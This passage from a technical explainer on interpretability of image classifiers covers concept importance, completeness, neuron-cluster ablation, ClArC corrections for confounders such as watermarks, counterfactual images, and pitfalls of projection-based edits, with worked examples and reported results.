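The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when all amounts except that of concept $i$ are fixed. Suppose a logit is 4 if an image has either of two marks, or both, and 0 if it has neither. If each mark is present half the time, independently of the other, the variance of the logit is 3. Varying only the first mark gives a variance of 4 when the second is absent and 0 when it is present. The average is 2, and dividing it by the total variance of 3 gives an index of 2/3 for each mark. Deleting one mark from an image that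 has both would not change the logit, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the mark is irrelevant. The index avoids this mistake, but varying concepts independently can produce combinations that never occur in real images.

### How much of the output do the concepts explain?

A list of concepts can be correct and still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues introduced a measure of this, completeness, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Its main term, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) presents it, is

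$$\sup_g \; P\left[\, y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}\big(g(c(x))\big) \right]$$

The vector $c(x)$ contains only the concept scores of image $x$. The function $g$ turns these scores back into activations, from which the rest of the network computes a probability $h_{y'}$ for each class. The measure is the share of images for which these probabilities recover the class $y$, using the best possible $g$.

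*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* proves a simpler formula for a single concept that is either present or absent and a model that outputs 1 or −1:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \left| \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell] \right| \, P(c(x) = \ell)$$

Suppose a fifth of the images have a tag, and the model predicts "horse" for 90% of the tagged images and half of the others. The mean output is 0.8 with the tag and 0 without it, so completeness is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.58, barely above guessing. If four fifths of the images had the tag, completeness would be 0.82. Because completeness is measured over the whole dataset, a rare confounder adds little to it, however strongly it affects single images.

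Completeness is also correlational. If the model predicted "horse" for 90% of images with grass and half of those without, grass would get the same score as an equally common tag, even if changing the grass had no effect on the prediction. Low completeness is good evidence that the list is missing something, but high completeness can't replace an intervention.

The class to recover should be the model's prediction, not the true label. Tan and colleagues measured how well global explanations recover each, using networks trained on tabular data. On records of pneumonia patients, an explanation built from averaged Shapley values predicted the true outcomes about as well as their own method (an AUC of 82.3% against 82.2%), but it reproduced the network's outputs less accurately (an error of 0.46 against 0.35).

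Yeh and colleagues divide completeness among the concepts using ConceptSHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. A concept's share is the amount by which adding it raises completeness, averaged over all orders in which the concepts can be added. Suppose completeness is 0.5 with no concepts and 0.9 with either or both of two duplicates. Whichever is added first raises completeness by 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.2. The analyst can also compute the shares for one class at a time.

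### Disabling groups of neurons

The same questions arise for clusters of neurons. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used spectral clustering to group the neurons of image classifiers. They set the strength of the link between two neurons by the size of the weight between them or by how closely their activations correlated. They scored each group separately for importance and coherence.

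To test a group's importance, they disabled all its neurons within one layer and measured the drop in accuracy. They repeated this with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Disabling a large group nearly always lowers accuracy more than disabling a small one, so the drop means little without this comparison.

Each group gets a percentile $p_i$ among its random counterparts, with a low value if it did unusually much damage. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of all $n$ groups in a network:

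$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

The first measure averages 0.98 if the clustering is no better than random. The second compares each group's drop $x$ with the mean drop $\mu$ of its random counterparts, by averaging $2x/(x+\mu)$ over the groups. This ratio is 1 if the two drops are equal and about 1.33 if $x$ is twice $\mu$. The table gives both measures for groups based on the weights of the whole network.

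| Network | Fisher statistic | Average of $2x/(x+\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

The Fisher statistic is above 0.98 in all five networks, but the average is below 1 in three of them. Clustering therefore found more highly important groups than chance would, though the typical group was often less important than a random one. Reporting only the most damaging cluster, or only the average, would leave out half of this result.

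To measure coherence, Hod and colleagues generated an image that excites all the neurons in a group as strongly as possible. Most clusterings produced groups that a single image could excite more strongly than random groups, which suggests that their neurons respond to related features. But disabling a group did not usually harm some classes much more than others. In VGG-16, disabling a group even spread the damage more evenly across classes than disabling a random group did. The researchers recommend using these scores to choose which groups to study further, because the scores don't show what a group does.

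### Correcting the network as a test

If a network relies on a confounder, making it ignore the confounder should help on images where the confounder is misleading and hurt on images where it is useful. This table shows an invented example, in which a tag usually accompanies horses:

| Group | Share of test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses with the tag | 48% | 98% | 90% |
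| Horses without the tag | 2% | 60% | 84% |
| Other animals with the tag | 2% | 40% | 86% |
| Other animals without the tag | 48% | 97% | 95% |
| All images | 100% | 95.6% | 92.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 84%, although overall accuracy falls. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* points out that a successful correction should lower accuracy on ordinary test data, so it is hard to distinguish a successful correction from general damage to the network. The analyst therefore needs the accuracy of each group, or a test set in which the confounder no longer indicates the class.

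Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of corrections based on a concept activation vector for the confounder. P-ClArC applies the projection formula whenever the network processes an image and needs no further training. A-ClArC continues the training and adds the confounder to random images of all classes, so that it stops being informative. RR-ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, continues the training with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the confounder:

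$$L_{RR}(x) = \left( \nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x)) \cdot v \right)^2$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity used to compute the TCAV score, so sensitivities of 0.6 and −0.2 give penalties of 0.36 and 0.04. Training pushes both sensitivities towards zero. The layers up to the chosen one stay frozen, because otherwise $v$ might stop representing the confounder.

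### What the corrections achieved

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* first tested A-ClArC on the partly coloured digits it also used to test SpRAy. Colouring every test image lowered the accuracy of some networks to about 10%. After A-ClArC, all the networks did nearly as well on these images as on ordinary test images, where accuracy was about 99%. P-ClArC also made the networks more accurate on coloured digits, but projecting out a random direction made them considerably less accurate. The improvement therefore depends on which direction is projected out.

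For ImageNet, they compared each corrected network with one that had received the same extra training without the correction. A-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the jigsaw pattern to about 50% and clearly helped with the Chinese watermark from "carton". It made little difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had hardly affected accuracy before the correction.

The experiments with hidden layers are weaker evidence because the researchers often added a concept activation vector to the activations and then used P-ClArC to remove the same vector. The table shows the mean probabilities for a network that classifies skin lesions. The vector was meant to represent coloured plasters, which occur only in images of harmless moles.

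| Layer and class | Original | After adding the vector | After projecting it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, correct class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input, "mole" | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Layer 4, correct class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Layer 4, "mole" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At the input, adding the vector lowered the "mole" probability to zero, so the vector can't represent something the network treats as evidence for moles. Projecting it out still reversed most of the effect. Recovery in such a test shows only that the projection removes what the researchers added. The researchers recognise this and also check what the vector represents.

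Dreyer and colleagues added three of their four confounders to the images artificially. They brightened hand X-rays of one age group, hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixels for one kind of skin lesion, and put a timestamp on half the pictures of tench, a fish. To strengthen the timestamp's influence, they added it to 0.1% of all training images and relabelled those "tench". The fourth confounder occurs naturally in CelebA, where people wearing collars are less often blond. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on ordinary test images and then on images that all contain the confounder.

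| Network and task | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, hand X-rays | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG-16, skin lesions | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| VGG-16, hair colour | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
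| EfficientNet-B0, hand X-rays | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hair colour | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the confounder in every row except one, where it tied with P-ClArC. It was also the best of these methods in all four tasks with ResNet-18. The gains are large enough to confirm that the networks relied on the confounders. On ordinary images, EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 percentage points on skin lesions and 4.6 on hair colour with RR-ClArC, although Dreyer and colleagues say that the method doesn't significantly hurt performance on such images.

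They also tested an older method that penalises relevance inside a marked area of the image. It helped with timestamps and collars but did not help VGG-16 on the brighter X-rays, where the confounder covers the whole image. On real data, Delzer and Bender's corrections with true group labels usually raised accuracy too, though the rare groups were too small for precise comparisons.

### Edited images can be unlike any training data

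If covering the tag with a grey rectangle lowers the network's score for "horse", the cause may be the rectangle rather than the missing tag, because the training photographs included no horses with a grey rectangle in the corner. The control patch corrects for the effect that any rectangle would have, but not for effects that depend on its position. For example, a rectangle might look like a border in the corner but like an object in the middle.

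The analyst can test whether the filling itself lowers the score by trying several fillings. If the score drops by a similar amount whether the analyst blurs the tag, paints over it or covers it with grass copied from nearby, the filling is probably not the cause. Lapuschkin and colleagues used five ways of padding aeroplane photographs for this reason. Retraining the network on images without tags would avoid strange inputs, but it would show what a new network can learn without tags rather than what the present one uses.

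Counterfactual images are a more realistic alternative. A counterfactual changes an image as little as possible while making the network predict a different class. Without further constraints, the smallest change is often faint noise that people can't see, so researchers use an image generator to keep the result realistic. If the "horse" prediction disappears when the generator replaces the tag with grass and leaves the horse intact, the network relied on the tag. The analyst doesn't have to suspect the tag beforehand, since comparing the two images reveals it.

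An analyst who already has a hypothesis can specify which feature the generator changes, as Rahman and colleagues did with skin images. Their test proved more reliable than TCAV. But a generator also learns from data, so if collars and short hair usually occur together, it may shorten the hair when adding a collar, and the change in the score will reflect both. It may also draw some features badly, as Rahman and colleagues' generator did with blue-whitish veils. The analyst should check what else changed and generate control images with an unrelated change of similar size.

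Counterfactuals can also correct a network. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), one of the methods that Delzer and Bender compared, takes altered images that changed the network's prediction but still belong to their original class, and adds them to the training data with their original labels. This breaks the association between the confounder and the class.

### Backup features can hide an effect

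If a photographer's pictures have both a tag and a distinctive border, the network may recognise them by either. Removing the tag then doesn't change the prediction, because the border is still there. The network can nearly always use another feature in place of a confounder, because confounders appear alongside valid features of the class.

This problem arises in *ReCAP* (2026), which shortens explanations by dropping concepts that don't affect the result. If two concepts are duplicates, dropping either one may leave the prediction unchanged even though dropping both would change it. The method therefore drops one concept at a time and checks again before dropping the next. An analyst can do the same by leaving the tag out, then testing whether the border has gained influence.

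*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) erases sets of concepts from a vision model's internal representation and searches for minimal sets whose erasure changes the predicted class. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it would be enough. For the photographer's pictures, the tag and the border would form such a set, although neither would on its own. With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. If the erasure leaves traces of the tag in the representation, the tag could seem irrelevant.

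An easier way to detect backup features is to add the tag or the border to images that have neither. If adding the tag raises the "horse" score when the border is absent, but removing it has no effect when the border is present, the model can probably use either feature to predict "horse". Finding no effect from removing a single feature is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

### Projections can remove too much or too little

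P-ClArC preserves the network's other information only if that information lies in directions perpendicular to the confounder's vector. Otherwise, the projection removes some of it too, which can greatly reduce accuracy. In the table of corrections, projecting out collars reduced VGG-16's accuracy on hair colour from 93.7% to 56.6% on ordinary images. An analyst who looked only at whether the predictions changed would have concluded that the network depended heavily on collars.

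In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the same happened on a smaller scale with a network that classifies faces by gender. Projecting out the vector for shirt collars at a late layer corrected 3.1% of the wrong predictions for women but made 0.9% of the correct ones wrong. If the network was about 94% accurate for women, as it was overall, about 2 predictions per 1,000 women were corrected and about 8 became wrong. The vector apparently also represented uncovered ears, which often accompany collars in pictures of men. For the class "stole", all the images with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no vector trained on them could isolate the corners.

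Better examples and pattern-based vectors reduce this problem. Dreyer and colleagues found that pattern-based vectors gave the best corrections. Restricting the penalty to one class also helps. A- and P-ClArC made VGG-16 worse at recognising digital clocks and other classes that resemble timestamps, while RR-ClArC could target "tench" alone and avoid this loss of accuracy.

A projection can also remove too little, because a network may represent a confounder in several directions. For EfficientNet-B0 on hair colour, P-ClArC lowered accuracy on images of people with collars from 58.3% to 55.0%, but RR-ClArC raised it to 77.6% using the same kind of vector. An analyst should therefore try another intervention before concluding from a failed projection that the network ignores a feature.
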